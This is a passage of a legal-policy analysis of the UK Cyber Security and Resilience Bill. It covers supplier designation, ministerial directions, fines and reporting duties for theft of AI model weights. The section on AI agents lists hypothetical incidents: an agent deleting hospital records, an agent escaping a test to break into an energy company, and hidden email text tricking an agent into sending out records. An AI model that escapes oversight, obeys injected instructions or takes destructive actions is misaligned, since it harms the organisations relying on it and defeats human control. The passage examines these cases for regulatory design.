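The remaining conditions are harder to meet. Customers could still use Gemini if DeepMind's research systems went down for a week. An intruder who planted a flaw in the next version could cause serious disruption, but Google already has a duty to manage risks to its live service, including those from its suppliers. The Information Commission would have to consider whether that duty was enough, and would probably decide that it was because Google controls DeepMind. Designation is possible under the clause but very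 unlikely.

### Consultation and duties

Before designating a supplier, the regulator would have to give it written reasons and a reasonable time to respond. It would also have to consult other regulators with a connection to the supplier. A designated supplier could appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, or ask the regulator to withdraw the designation if circumstances changed, according to the UK government's *Designating critical suppliers*.

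Several regulators could designate the same supplier. The supplier of a general-purpose model could receive separate notices from the health, energy and water regulators about the same servers. The Bill would require the regulators to coordinate, but it would not make any one of them responsible for AI.

Secondary legislation will set out the duties. The government's examples include stronger defences, plans for responding to incidents, checks on the supplier's own suppliers and early notice of serious incidents. It has promised that the duties will not be stricter than those on other organisations under the NIS Regulations. A designated developer would therefore not face special rules for resisting foreign intelligence services, however valuable its models were.

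Lord Ravensdale wanted to narrow the test further. His amendment would have prevented regulators from designating a supplier solely because it served one operator, and would have focused the power on failures that could spread through the economy. This would have spared many specialist companies from regulation, but left a single hospital trust that relied on one of them exposed. Large AI developers would have benefited less, because so many industries use their models.

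### The power to add further activities

Clause 24 would let the Secretary of State make regulations specifying a new "essential activity" if they consider it essential to the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society in the UK or any part of it. Further regulations could impose security requirements on companies that carry on the activity in the UK, wherever they are based, and on their important suppliers.

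The minister would first have to consult whoever they considered appropriate, and then both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations. This is much quicker than passing an Act, but MPs would normally have to accept or reject the whole instrument and could not rewrite a bad definition of AI. The power is attractive because it is broad, but its breadth is also the main objection to it, since a minister could create a substantial regime for a new industry with far less debate than this Bill has had.

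Supplying frontier models could plausibly qualify. If hospitals, banks and government departments came to depend on a few models, a minister could reasonably decide that supplying them was essential to the economy. If there was decent evidence for that decision, the courts would be reluctant to replace the minister's judgement with their own.

Ministers have read "essential" more narrowly. In committee, the minister spoke of keeping the lights on, the taps running and the NHS going, where there was little or no alternative, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*. There are at least three large AI developers, so each could argue that its rivals are alternatives. The government also left food out of the Bill, although food is classed as critical national infrastructure and people need it every day. Since the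 government would not add supermarkets in 2026, it is unlikely to add AI developers soon. However, these explanations would not bind a later minister.

Clause 24 is harder to apply to training models than to supplying them, because hospitals could keep using existing models if all training in London stopped. A minister could argue that the economy depends on future models, but the same argument would apply to almost any promising industry. National security is not one of the criteria in clause 24, so the clause does not cover the best reason for protecting an unreleased model, which is that a hostile state might steal it. Separate powers would let ministers give directions on national security grounds.

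The minister might not need to specify training as an essential activity. Under clause 29, regulations about an essential activity can cover any system "associated" with the systems used for it. Two systems are associated if a compromise of one would be likely to put the other at greater risk. If a laboratory keeps a research copy of a model that also serves British hospitals, a thief who took the copy could study it for weaknesses and use them against the live version. On that argument, the two systems are associated, and regulations could require the laboratory to protect both, which would close the largest gap in the cloud computing rules.

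The argument is weaker for a model that has never been released, because there is no live copy to attack. A minister would have to show some other connection, such as an administrator account with access to both the training system and the servers customers use. Many laboratories probably have such connections, but a well-run one would try to remove them.

Ministers could also regulate developers without adding a new essential activity. Cloud computing services and managed services would count as essential activities from the start, and regulations could set different requirements for different kinds of provider. If selling access to a model is already a cloud computing service, a minister could write rules for cloud providers that offer general-purpose models, including limits on who may copy the weights. These regulations would still need consultation and the approval of both Houses, but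 nobody would have to decide whether AI was essential to the economy.

Ministers could choose an existing regulator or designate another body with public functions. AISI has the most relevant knowledge, but it relies on developers' cooperation to test their models. Giving it the power to fine developers could make that cooperation more reliable, or make their researchers much more careful about what they tell it.

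### Penalties and demands for information

The current NIS Regulations have three penalty bands, with maximum fines of £1 million, £8.5 million and £17 million. The government thinks the top figure is too low for large companies because paying it can cost less than complying. The Bill would replace the three bands with two and allow higher penalties under any regulations that ministers make with their new powers.

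| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Less serious, such as failing to register | £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| More serious, such as failing to secure systems or report an incident | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Breach of regulations made under the new powers | Up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

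For a company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine for a serious breach would rise from £17 million to £800 million. The 10% ceiling would allow a fine of £2 billion. When setting a fine, a regulator would have to consider the effect of the breach, what the company did to put it right and its previous record.

The maximum fine depends heavily on whose turnover counts. DeepMind's own revenue, for example, is tiny compared with Alphabet's. According to the UK government's *Enforcement* (2025), regulators may be able to include other companies in a group, for example where a parent influenced the decision that led to the breach. But the government intends to keep the turnover figure proportionate to the regulated services provided in the UK. Later regulations will define turnover, which could change an American developer's maximum fine by hundreds of millions of pounds.

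Regulators would also gain a broader power to demand information. They could use it on companies that do not yet have duties under the Regulations, and it would cover records stored abroad. The Information Commission could ask OpenAI or Anthropic how its model interface works to decide whether the company is a cloud provider. It could ask Google which company receives DeepMind's research. Refusing to answer would fall into the higher penalty band.

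## Ministerial powers over AI agents and national security threats

Most of the Bill's duties fall on categories of company, but it would also let ministers intervene in particular cases. They could do so when an AI agent may have gone out of control, when a threat to computer systems endangers national security, or when an important organisation relies on a supplier that ministers distrust. They would mostly use these powers on organisations that use AI rather than those that build it. The national security power is the most likely exception, because a minister might be able to use it to order a developer to protect its model weights.

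### The clause on AI agents

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to MPs on 12 October, Narayan (2026) warned of serious incidents in which AI agents behave unexpectedly or go beyond their instructions. Narayan, by then the minister for AI at the Cabinet Office, said the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for instance through the reporting of near misses. The government tabled a new clause a week later, and the Lords agreed it on 26 October. The wording may have changed when the Bill returned to the Commons.

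The clause lets ministers make regulations that give the Secretary of State functions where a compromise may be due to "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The word "may" is important because investigators often cannot tell at first whether an agent, an intruder or an ordinary bug caused the damage. If ministers had to prove the cause before investigating, the power would be nearly useless.

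Elsewhere in the Bill, "compromise" covers anything that harms a system's security, availability or reliability, as well as unauthorised access to its data. If the word has the same meaning here, an incident needs no attacker. These examples show how the trigger might work:

| Incident | Loss of oversight or control of an agent? |
|---|---|
| A hospital's agent deletes patient records to free up storage | Probably |
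| A laboratory's agent escapes a test and breaks into an energy company | Yes |
| Hidden text in an email tricks a hospital's agent into sending out records | Probably, since the hospital no longer controls it |
| A criminal tells an agent to break into a bank, and it obeys | Doubtful, since the criminal controls it |
| A spy uses a researcher's password to copy model weights | No |

The clause would therefore do little about the theft that worries MI5, unless the thief used one of the laboratory's own agents or an agent copied the weights out on its own initiative.

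Ministers would define important terms in later regulations. For example, they would need to decide whether a simple program that calls a model once an hour is an agent, and how much human checking counts as oversight. An engineer who approves 400 of an agent's actions an hour is formally overseeing it, but can't have read many of them. Leaving such questions open is defensible when the technology changes every few months, but it means Parliament has been voting on a power without knowing how far it will extend.

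The regulations could provide for inspections, tests, evidence gathering and penalties. In the case of the deleted records, an inspector would want the log of the agent's actions, its instructions and the exact version of the model it used. The inspector might then run the agent again on a copy of the hospital's system to see if it repeated the mistake. The inspector would need to act quickly, because a developer can replace a model within days and the hospital may have no way to get the old version back.

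AISI already tests new models by agreement. Narayan confirmed that it was evaluating the latest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with the laboratories and the American government about keeping its pre-release access. The new clause covers situations where something has already gone wrong and a company has more reason not to cooperate.

Companies will have no duties under the clause when the Bill becomes law, because ministers must first consult and put regulations to a vote in Parliament. Telecompaper also reports that a consultation with industry will follow. Meanwhile, the Cabinet Office is working with the NCSC, DCMS and AISI on a plan for how government should respond when agents cause serious harm. The plan needs no legislation, but the government cannot use it to force a company to hand over its logs.

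### Whom the clause reaches

According to the government's factsheet on agentic AI resilience measures, updated on 3 November, the duties fall on regulated operators, and building the technology does not by itself bring a company within the measures' scope. Press reports gave the same account.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause far more broadly, arguing that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make developers test their models. On her account, a developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model or builds on its publicly available weights.

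The word "merely" allows both accounts to be partly right. Building a model does not by itself bring a company into the regime, but selling it in certain ways might. A developer designated as a critical supplier would be a regulated person like any other, and the factsheet includes no exemption for designated suppliers that are also developers.

Smith makes that designation sound too easy. An energy company's use of a model is not enough, because the regulator must also find that the developer supplies the company directly and that an incident would probably cause significant disruption. Her example of public weights is even weaker. If the energy company downloads the files and runs them itself, the developer may not know that the company is using its model, and an outage at the developer would not affect the company's copy.

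The rules are more likely to cover frontier AI developers as cloud computing providers. If a pay-per-token interface is a cloud service, OpenAI and Anthropic are already regulated for it without needing to be designated.

Smith is right that a foreign head office does not protect a company. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill covers listed types of provider that serve the UK, wherever they are established. But this was true of the Bill long before October, and it generally would not cover a company that serves nobody in the UK.

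The hardest case is an escaped agent that breaks into an energy company, which is plausible after the escapes that prompted the NCSC's warning in August. The energy company is the regulated operator, but it never chose to use the agent and knows almost nothing about it. The laboratory has the logs and the model. If the factsheet is right, ministers could examine the energy company thoroughly and still be unable to make an unregulated laboratory hand over its evidence.

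A laboratory regulated as a cloud provider would have weaker grounds to refuse, but it could argue that the agent ran on a research system unconnected with its cloud service. The regulations will have to address this argument to be of much use.

On the whole, the factsheet's account is the safer one. The clause creates no category for AI developers, and it would be surprising if a minister could use it to bring in an entire industry that the government has repeatedly said the Bill does not target. A developer that has duties for another reason would probably still face inspections and tests under the clause.

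Smith also objects to the timing. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial amendments, and they had a week to consider it. According to UK Parliament, the Lords committee that examines the powers bills give to ministers published its report on this Bill on 21 July, too early to cover the clause. The later consultation partly addresses this complaint, though MPs will not normally be able to amend the regulations that follow.

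She also worries that Britain will get new models late. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK relative to the US, and 11% in the EU. Those delays happened without this clause, so the figures can't be used to measure its effect, and a power to investigate incidents does not require anyone to seek approval before a launch. A cautious developer might still refuse to sell to hospitals and energy companies, which would then have to use older models or less careful suppliers.

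### Directions on national security grounds

Clause 43 of the Bill gives ministers a separate power that applies whether or not an AI agent has done anything. As introduced, it allowed the Secretary of State to give a direction to a regulated person if a compromise of that person's systems, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. The Secretary of State had to consider the direction necessary and proportionate. A direction could cover how the regulated person managed its systems, or require it to reduce the risks to an essential service.

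In August 2026 Baroness Lloyd tabled government amendments that would widen this power considerably, although the final text may differ from hers. The amendment list published by UK Parliament shows that ministers could also direct organisations outside the ordinary regime, once regulations had named them or described their type. Such an organisation would have to meet one of these tests:

- It carries on an activity in the UK that the minister considers essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society.
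- It provides goods or services without which such an activity "would be at risk of disruption".

The second test is easier to meet than the one for critical suppliers because the company does not have to supply anyone directly and a risk of disruption is enough. Ministers could therefore name and direct a developer whose model reaches a hospital only through another company's product, provided that the hospital depended on it.

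The power also suits the theft of weights better than most of the Bill does. Its definition of a compromise includes unauthorised access and a loss of confidentiality, so a theft counts even if no service stops. It also covers any systems "associated" with those behind the essential service, in the same sense as in clause 29, which could include a research copy of a model that hospitals use.

Suppose a developer's model supports emergency care at twenty hospitals, and the NCSC learns that a foreign intelligence service has the password of one of the developer's London researchers. If regulations already covered the developer, a minister could order it to close the account, restrict copying from its research systems and report back within 48 hours. Official advice to AI companies could not force the developer to take these steps.

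Like clause 24, however, this power mostly excludes unreleased models, because they support no essential activity. It is odd that a power meant to protect national security depends on a test of economic and social importance. Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough proposed letting ministers specify an essential activity because of its effect on national security or defence, but their amendment applied to clause 24 and would not have changed the separate definition for directions.

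Google DeepMind is again an awkward case because the British company may not provide anything essential itself. A minister might have to direct whichever Google company provides Gemini, and leave that company to control what DeepMind's staff can access.

The amendments would also let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister who is usually based in the Cabinet Office, use all the powers in this part of the Bill. This would let a minister close to the government's AI specialists give an order without waiting for DCMS to do it.

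A minister could tell a regulator to monitor whether a company obeyed a direction. The Bill also provides for inspections, formal notices of a breach and fines. As introduced, it set the maximum fine for disobeying a direction at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Ministers could vary or revoke a direction, and would have to keep directions under review.

The main weakness is secrecy. Clause 43 directions normally go before Parliament, but ministers can remove material for reasons of national security. On 10 February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked whether "some mechanism of Parliament" could scrutinise redacted directions, and the minister said yes. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Spencer sought the chair's advice on that answer two weeks later,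 so it had evidently not settled the matter. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing an order to close a compromised account would warn the spy using it. But unless a committee or commissioner can see the full text, outsiders would have to trust ministers that an order was proportionate.

### High-risk suppliers

Lloyd's amendments include a second kind of direction, aimed at an organisation's suppliers. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) describes it as a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. Ministers already have a similar power over telecoms networks.

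A minister could give an operator a "vendor-related direction" if the operator's use of another company's goods, services or facilities created or could create a risk to national security, even if no compromise had occurred or was imminent. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and regulations would first have to name the operator or describe its type. Those regulations could cover the same organisations as the wider version of clause 43.

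The direction binds the operator that uses the product and puts no duty on the vendor. These are some of the things a minister could require, with examples involving AI:

| Type of requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Restriction on use | A bank may use a model to translate letters but not to approve payments |
| Ban on installation | A water company may not install the next version of a model |
| Removal or modification | A hospital trust must cut off an agent's access to patient records |
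| Information | An energy company must list every system that runs the model |
| Expert help | An operator must appoint an approved security specialist to help it comply |

The powers apply whether or not the vendor is British, wherever it provides the product from, and whether or not the operator uses the product inside the UK. The text does not name any country. Ministers probably have in mind products like a Chinese model with public weights, but an American model would be covered on the same terms if they thought it dangerous enough.

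A frontier developer could be the operator. If regulations covered Google as a cloud provider, a minister could order it to stop using a particular contractor or piece of hardware in the systems that serve Gemini. Such an order would help against a thief who attacked the developer through a supplier, but not against one who recruited an employee.

The direction would have to identify the operator, the vendor and the product, and give the operator reasonable time to comply. The minister would normally have to give reasons and consult both companies, but could skip either step if it would harm national security. Both companies could also be ordered to keep quiet.

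Ministers would publish a notice of each direction, leaving out anything that would damage security or unreasonably harm a company's commercial interests. An annual report to Parliament would give the number of directions and the kinds of services affected. These safeguards are decent for routine cases, but they could leave very little on the public record in a sensitive case.

The regulations that identify operators would normally need approval from both Houses. In an urgent case, ministers could make them at once, but they would lapse after 28 days, excluding long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them. Anything already done under them would remain valid. A minister could therefore order an operator to remove a model in the first week, and the removal would stand even if Parliament rejected the regulations in the fourth week.

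Lord Clement-Jones wanted at least eight weeks of public consultation before any general direction to a type of regulated person, except in urgent cases. He exempted national security directions to a specific company. This distinction is sensible because a general rule about AI suppliers could affect hundreds of operators that present no immediate danger.

The amendments would also let ministers set up a compulsory referral scheme. Operators would have to tell the government about certain transactions before or after making them, and wait for it to decide whether to issue a direction. The regulations could select transactions by their value, their importance to an essential service or the identity of the vendor. For example, hospitals might have to refer every contract with one named AI company.

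Such a scheme would catch risky products before operators came to depend on them, when refusing them would cause little disruption. It could also delay ordinary purchases, particularly as ministers could give themselves the power to extend or pause the deadline for a decision. A model that was the best available when a hospital referred the contract may be out of date by the time the hospital gets an answer.

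### An order the developer cannot receive

Suppose a British electricity network company pays a foreign developer for a model that forecasts demand. The company runs the model on its own servers and installs an update every month. It keeps its old forecasting software, which is less accurate but works. The developer has no office in Britain and sells nothing else there. British intelligence then learns that a hostile state has placed someone in the team that prepares the updates.

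Ministers would like the developer to remove that person and have its next update tested, but they have no power to order either:

- The developer provides no cloud service, because the customer runs the model itself.
- It does not manage the network company's IT.
- Losing the model would not disrupt the electricity supply, so the developer is neither a critical supplier nor a provider of essential services for the purposes of clause 43.
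- No AI agent has escaped anyone's oversight, so the October clause does not apply.

The network company, by contrast, carries on an essential activity, and its use of the updates could endanger national security. If regulations already cover the company, the minister can issue a vendor-related direction that forbids the next update immediately and requires the company to remove the model within 60 days. The minister could also order the company to keep the direction secret, and would probably not consult the developer, because doing so might alert the person in the update team.

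The network company must go back to its old software or face a fine. The developer loses a customer, but it can keep the same staff and keep sending the same updates to everyone else, and its weights are no safer than before.

The answer changes if the network company has scrapped its old software and can't balance supply and demand without the model. The developer then provides something essential, so ministers could name it in regulations and give it its own direction. But a fine would be difficult to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Britain. Removing the model would also be much more dangerous, and the minister would have to weigh the risk of sabotage against the risk that removal would cause a blackout.

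## Whether theft of model weights must be reported

Ministers can order a developer to close a compromised account only if they know about the compromise, and the developer will often be the first to find out. Under the law in force in December 2026, a developer that discovers that a foreign state has copied its best model probably does not have to tell any British authority. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make some of these thefts reportable, depending on which system the thief broke into and who runs it.

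### A theft with no outage

Suppose a foreign intelligence service obtains the password of a researcher at a London laboratory. Over three weekends, its hackers copy two terabytes of model weights from servers in London. They take nothing else, so no personal data leaves the laboratory's systems, and its products keep working. Six weeks later, an engineer notices the transfers in old logs, and the security team confirms the theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

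The NIS Regulations of 2018 define an incident as an event with "an actual adverse effect" on the security of computer systems. Security includes the confidentiality of data, so the theft of model weights is an incident even if nothing stops working. But companies have to report only some incidents.

A digital service provider, such as a cloud company, must report an incident that has a "substantial impact" on the provision of its service, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The provider has to consider the number of users affected, the length of the incident, the area it covered, the disruption to the service, and the effect on the economy and society. The EU originally put figures on this test, and the Information Commissioner's Office replaced them with lower ones for Britain in January 2022. Any one of four outcomes is enough:

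| Outcome | EU figure | British figure | Does the theft qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service unavailable | Over 5 million user-hours | Over 750,000 user-hours | No |
| Data loses its confidentiality, integrity or authenticity | Over 100,000 users affected | Over 15,000 users affected | Probably not |
| Risk to public safety, public security or life | Any | Any | Arguable |
| Material damage to a single user | Over €1 million | Over £850,000 | No |

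A user-hour is one user without the service for one hour. A complete outage of a service with three million British users would pass the British figure in just over 15 minutes. The provider would have to report that outage, but might never have to report the theft of the model's weights.

The second row covers confidentiality, and the weights are no longer confidential. But its figure is a number of affected users, and the hackers copied the laboratory's data, not its customers'. The third row offers a stronger case for reporting, because a hostile state with a stolen model could well be a risk to public security. The laboratory's lawyers would reply that the duty applies only to an incident that affects the provision of the service, and that the four outcomes only help to measure that impact. Customers noticed nothing, so there was no impact to measure. The lawyers' reading is probably the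 better one, though a regulator could reasonably contest it.

The government also thinks the current rules miss thefts of this kind. On 10 February 2026 Narayan told the MPs examining the Bill that organisations have to report an incident only once it has significantly affected the continuity of a service. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), he gave two examples of incidents that go unreported: a ransomware gang steals confidential data without disrupting the service, and a hostile state hides in a water company's network and waits. His account fits operators of essential services better than digital providers, which must also report data theft if it affects enough users. Even so, digital providers would mostly not have to report stolen model weights either.

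The rules depend so heavily on the number of users partly because users and hours are easy to count, while the harm from a stolen model could take years to appear and be hard to trace to the theft.

### A wider definition of an incident

Clause 15 of the Bill would extend the definition to an event "capable of having" an adverse effect on the operation or security of computer systems. The wording alarmed some of the companies that would have to apply it. The trade association techUK argued that any phishing email is technically capable of having a significant impact on a badly defended company, so trivial reports would overwhelm regulators. In the Lords, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed replacing "capable of having" with "likely to have", according to UK Parliament's list of amendments from late August.

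The complaint is overstated for cloud companies, because the wider definition is only the first step. In the text that UK Parliament published when the Bill was introduced, a digital provider has to report an incident only if it meets two further conditions:

1. It has affected, or is affecting, the operation or security of the systems the provider relies on for its service.
2. Its impact in the UK has been, is or is likely to be significant.

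A phishing email that nobody opens fails the first condition. Narayan told the committee that unsuccessful phishing emails would clearly not be reportable.

If the hackers copied the weights from the servers that answer customers' requests, the theft meets the first condition, because the security of those servers has failed. The second condition is harder. The provider must consider seven factors, the first four of which are the extent of any disruption, the number of users affected, the duration of the incident and its geographical area. Of these four, only duration matters much here, because the copying went on for three weekends. The sixth factor, the effect on users' own computer systems, matters only if the thief uses the model against them.

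The seventh factor is the impact on the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. A laboratory might lose its lead over a foreign rival, which could cost the British economy a good deal in the long run, but that cost would be difficult to estimate soon after the theft.

### Two words removed in September

The fifth factor matters most for stolen weights. As introduced, it covered the confidentiality, authenticity, integrity or availability of data relating to "users of" the service. That plainly included customers' documents, but it included weights only if a customer had paid for its own altered version of the model.

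Baroness Lloyd tabled amendments in August to delete the words "users of", so that the provider would have to consider any data relating to the service itself. She proposed the same change for essential services and managed services. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that the government had widened the range of data that providers must consider. The second of the two committee sittings listed by UK Parliament was held the day before, so peers had probably accepted the amendments by then, although the final wording could still differ.

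The weights of a live model are surely data relating to the service, because the service cannot run without them. The change therefore brings them into the assessment for the first time. Not every theft of weights becomes reportable, because the provider must still judge whether the impact in the UK is likely to be significant, and confidentiality is only one of the factors.

On balance, the theft of a frontier model by a hostile state should count as likely to have a significant impact. An intelligence service presumably steals a model in order to use it, and a model that can find flaws in software is useful for attacking British companies. A laboratory could reasonably argue that it need not report the theft because the thief has so far harmed nobody in Britain, might never do so, and might be more interested in copying the training method than in attacking anyone. It could also point out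 that national security is not among the seven factors. But relying on this argument would be unwise, because the maximum fine for failing to report is 4% of worldwide turnover.

Ministers could remove most of this doubt when they set the thresholds for each sector, which they have promised to consult on and put in secondary legislation before the duty starts. If the thresholds are again based only on users and hours, the theft of weights could fall outside the regime despite the September change. Ministers could prevent that by adding a threshold for the theft of any model that the provider itself treats as too dangerous to release without safeguards. Laboratories already make that judgement under their own safety frameworks, so this would add little work.

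### Live copies and research copies

The result changes if the hackers take a research copy from a separate system. The provider does not rely on that system to serve its customers, so the theft fails the first condition and the fifth factor is not considered.

A laboratory might have to report the theft of model weights from its research systems if the hackers used a researcher's password that also gave access to its live servers. The stolen password would compromise the security of those servers even if the hackers never used it to enter them. If the password worked only on research systems, the laboratory would probably have nothing to report, even if the stolen model was newer and more capable than anything on sale.

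This rewards laboratories for keeping research and live systems apart, which is good security practice. But the laboratories with the best separation would have to report the fewest thefts, and would not have to report some that the government would badly want to know about.

### The first 72 hours

A digital provider would have 24 hours from becoming aware of a reportable incident to send an initial notification, and 72 hours from the same moment to send a full one. If the laboratory became aware at 9 a.m. on Monday, its notifications would be due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and 9 a.m. on Thursday. The six weeks before anyone looked at the logs would not count towards these deadlines, but the regulator might ask why the laboratory had not checked them sooner.

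The initial notification needs to include only the provider's name, the service concerned and brief details of the incident. The full notification must cover what the provider knows about the incident's timing, nature and impact, and whether it is continuing. If an incident at another regulated company caused this one, the provider must name that company.

Both notifications would go to the NCSC at the same time as to the regulator. If a foreign state stole the weights, the NCSC's copy would be much more useful than the regulator's. The Information Commission can investigate whether the laboratory broke the rules, but the NCSC may recognise the attackers' methods, know of other victims and be able to warn another laboratory before its weights are stolen too.

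It is less clear when a laboratory becomes "aware". The period starts when the provider knows that a reportable incident has occurred, and whether a theft of weights is reportable depends on a judgement about its impact. A laboratory could spend ten days taking legal advice and then say it became aware on the tenth. Bradley Thomas, a Conservative MP, asked the minister whether an organisation would face consequences if a regulator later decided it should have reported sooner. Narayan said he expected regulators to set out their expectations in guidance and to assess timeliness as part of a company's wider compliance, but not as "an exclusive or primary aspect". This leaves a reluctant laboratory some room to delay.

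Seventy-two hours is also a short time to understand an espionage operation. Investigators may need weeks to find out how the attackers got the password, whether they still have access and what else they copied. The Bill as introduced did not require any later report. Baroness Harding proposed a final report a month after the full notification, covering the root cause, the severity and the steps taken in response, with interim updates if the regulator asked for them. For digital providers, her amendment would have let AISI, as well as the Information Commission, request an update. Including AISI is a good idea because it could judge what a thief might do with a particular model far better than a data protection regulator could.

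### Telling the customers

Clause 16 would require a cloud company to identify the customers an incident was likely to have adversely affected and tell them about it. Business Quarter reports that this duty follows the full notification, and that providers would have to keep those customers informed as the incident developed. The current Regulations do not require companies to notify customers.

If only the weights are stolen, the laboratory may have nobody to notify. An insurer that uses the model to summarise claims letters has lost no data or service. Its remaining risk is that the thief finds weaknesses in the stolen copy and uses them to attack the insurer. That risk is far more serious for a customer that has given an agent access to its computer network. The laboratory could reasonably notify that customer and not the insurer, but it would have to judge how likely such an attack was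 with very little evidence.

If the thief also took a model fine-tuned for a particular customer, that customer has a stronger claim to be told, because the model's weights may reveal something about the examples the customer supplied, such as confidential contracts.

### Three versions of the same theft

**The laboratory is unregulated.** It might do only research for other companies in its group, as DeepMind Technologies Limited does, and sell nothing to the public. Neither the 2018 Regulations nor the Bill would require it to tell anyone about the theft. The October clause on AI agents would not apply either, since no agent was involved. The NCSC might learn of the theft from its own intelligence before it heard from the laboratory.

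A laboratory that sells access to its models through a pay-per-token interface is probably a cloud provider. Under the 2018 rules it probably has no duty to report the theft. Under the Bill it would probably have to notify the Information Commission and the NCSC if the hackers broke into its live systems, but not if they reached only its research systems.

Suppose the weights are stolen from an otherwise unregulated laboratory that keeps its servers in another company's data centre, and the data centre is large enough to come under the Bill. The data centre's operator would report to Ofcom and the NCSC, with the same deadlines but a much wider test. It would have to report an incident that "could have had" a significant impact on its systems or the continuity of its service, so near misses count, as well as an incident with "any other impact" in the UK that was significant.

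Read literally, that last phrase covers the theft of a frontier model from a tenant's server over the internet, even if the building's power, cooling and locks all worked. It does not mention users, disruption or the landlord's own systems. A court might read it more narrowly, since the rest of the provision concerns the data centre service. But Narayan told MPs that the government wanted a wider range of reports from data centres because so much of the economy depends on them.

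The widest reporting duty in the Bill falls on the landlord, the company least likely to know that the theft happened. The landlord has to report only what it is aware of. It sees how much electricity the laboratory's servers use, and perhaps how much traffic leaves the building, but not normally whose password opened which file. The laboratory knows about the theft but has no duty to tell the landlord.

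If the hackers got in by bribing one of the landlord's technicians, the landlord may discover the breach first. It would have to tell Ofcom and the NCSC, then the laboratory as an affected customer. Clause 16 as introduced requires the landlord to tell customers "as soon as reasonably practicable" after the full notification, with no fixed number of hours. A landlord that took the full 72 hours to make that notification could leave the laboratory uninformed while the thief went on copying. Harding's amendment would have required the landlord to notify customers within 24 hours of becoming aware of the breach, which is much more sensible when only the customer can cut off access to the files.

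The table sets out who would have to tell whom. The 2018 rules probably require no report in any of these cases.

| Theft | Duty under the Bill |
|---|---|
| From an unregulated laboratory's own small server room | None |
| From a cloud provider's live servers | Laboratory tells the Information Commission, the NCSC and any customers likely to suffer |
| From a cloud provider's separate research system | Probably none |
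| Over the internet, from a tenant's servers in a regulated data centre | Landlord arguably tells Ofcom, the NCSC and the laboratory, but only if it finds out |
| Through the landlord's own staff or systems | Landlord tells Ofcom, the NCSC and the laboratory |

Few laboratories own a large enough data centre in Britain, but one that did would find it hardest to justify not reporting a theft. As the operator, it would face the wider test, and it would also know about the theft. The words "any other impact" could then cover research copies and even unreleased models, which the cloud rules mostly do not cover.

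### What happens to the report

Some laboratories will worry that a report to the government will become public. For data centres, Ofcom or the NCSC could inform the public about an incident, or Ofcom could direct the operator to do so, if publicity was needed to manage the incident or was otherwise in the public interest. They would have to consult the operator first and leave out anything that might harm its security. The Bill as introduced gives the operator's commercial interests the same protection when officials share information with other regulated companies, but not when they make a public announcement.

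The NCSC could also warn a foreign counterpart about a data centre incident that had a significant effect on data centres in that country. Copying files in London would not have that effect. In October the government said it would restrict international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper. The United States belongs to Five Eyes, so the restriction would not stop British officials from talking to the Americans about a theft from an American-owned laboratory if the Bill otherwise allowed it.

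### The debate on AI in incident reports

A full notification would not have to state whether AI played any part in an incident. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled amendments to change that, and the committee debated them on 5 February 2026. They would have made three changes:

- A company deciding whether an incident was significant would have considered whether it involved a new kind of failure in a machine learning system, even if someone had prevented the harm.
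- Full notifications would have described any such system and its part in the incident.
- The NCSC would have passed the relevant technical information to AISI within 72 hours.

Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister, moved the amendments without discussing their purpose with Mohamed. He thought they were meant to collect evidence on how often AI contributes to security breaches, and he asked the minister how large the problem was.

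Narayan did not give a figure. According to the record of that day's sitting (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026), he called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and said that singling out AI would give "undue priority" to one source of risk. He pointed to AISI and to the government's work on risks where people use AI. Spencer withdrew the amendment.

This answer has some merit, because attackers change their tools constantly and a form with a box for every technology would soon be out of date. But a form can ask about AI without dropping any other question, and officials cannot tell whether AI deserves priority if nobody records its role. The government also changed course eight months later, when it tabled a clause specifically about AI agents.

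Mohamed's amendments mainly addressed AI as a cause of incidents, whereas a theft of weights makes AI the target. But such a theft is arguably an incident "associated with" a machine learning system, and one that "materially involves" it, so some of the amendments' wording could have covered it. If so, AISI would have received the technical details within three days of the NCSC being told. The Bill as introduced gives AISI no such entitlement.

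### Data protection and contracts

Under the UK GDPR, an organisation must tell the Information Commission about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. This duty applies to AI laboratories, but only for personal data, and the hackers in this example took none.

In practice, the theft of model weights often raises questions about personal data. Models can memorise fragments of their training text, including names and addresses, and European data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Their opinion does not bind Britain, but it gives a cautious laboratory a reason to consider whether its weights contain personal data. An intruder with a researcher's password may also have read staff emails. The laboratory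 might therefore have to report the exposure of the emails under data protection law, but not the theft of a model worth hundreds of millions of pounds.

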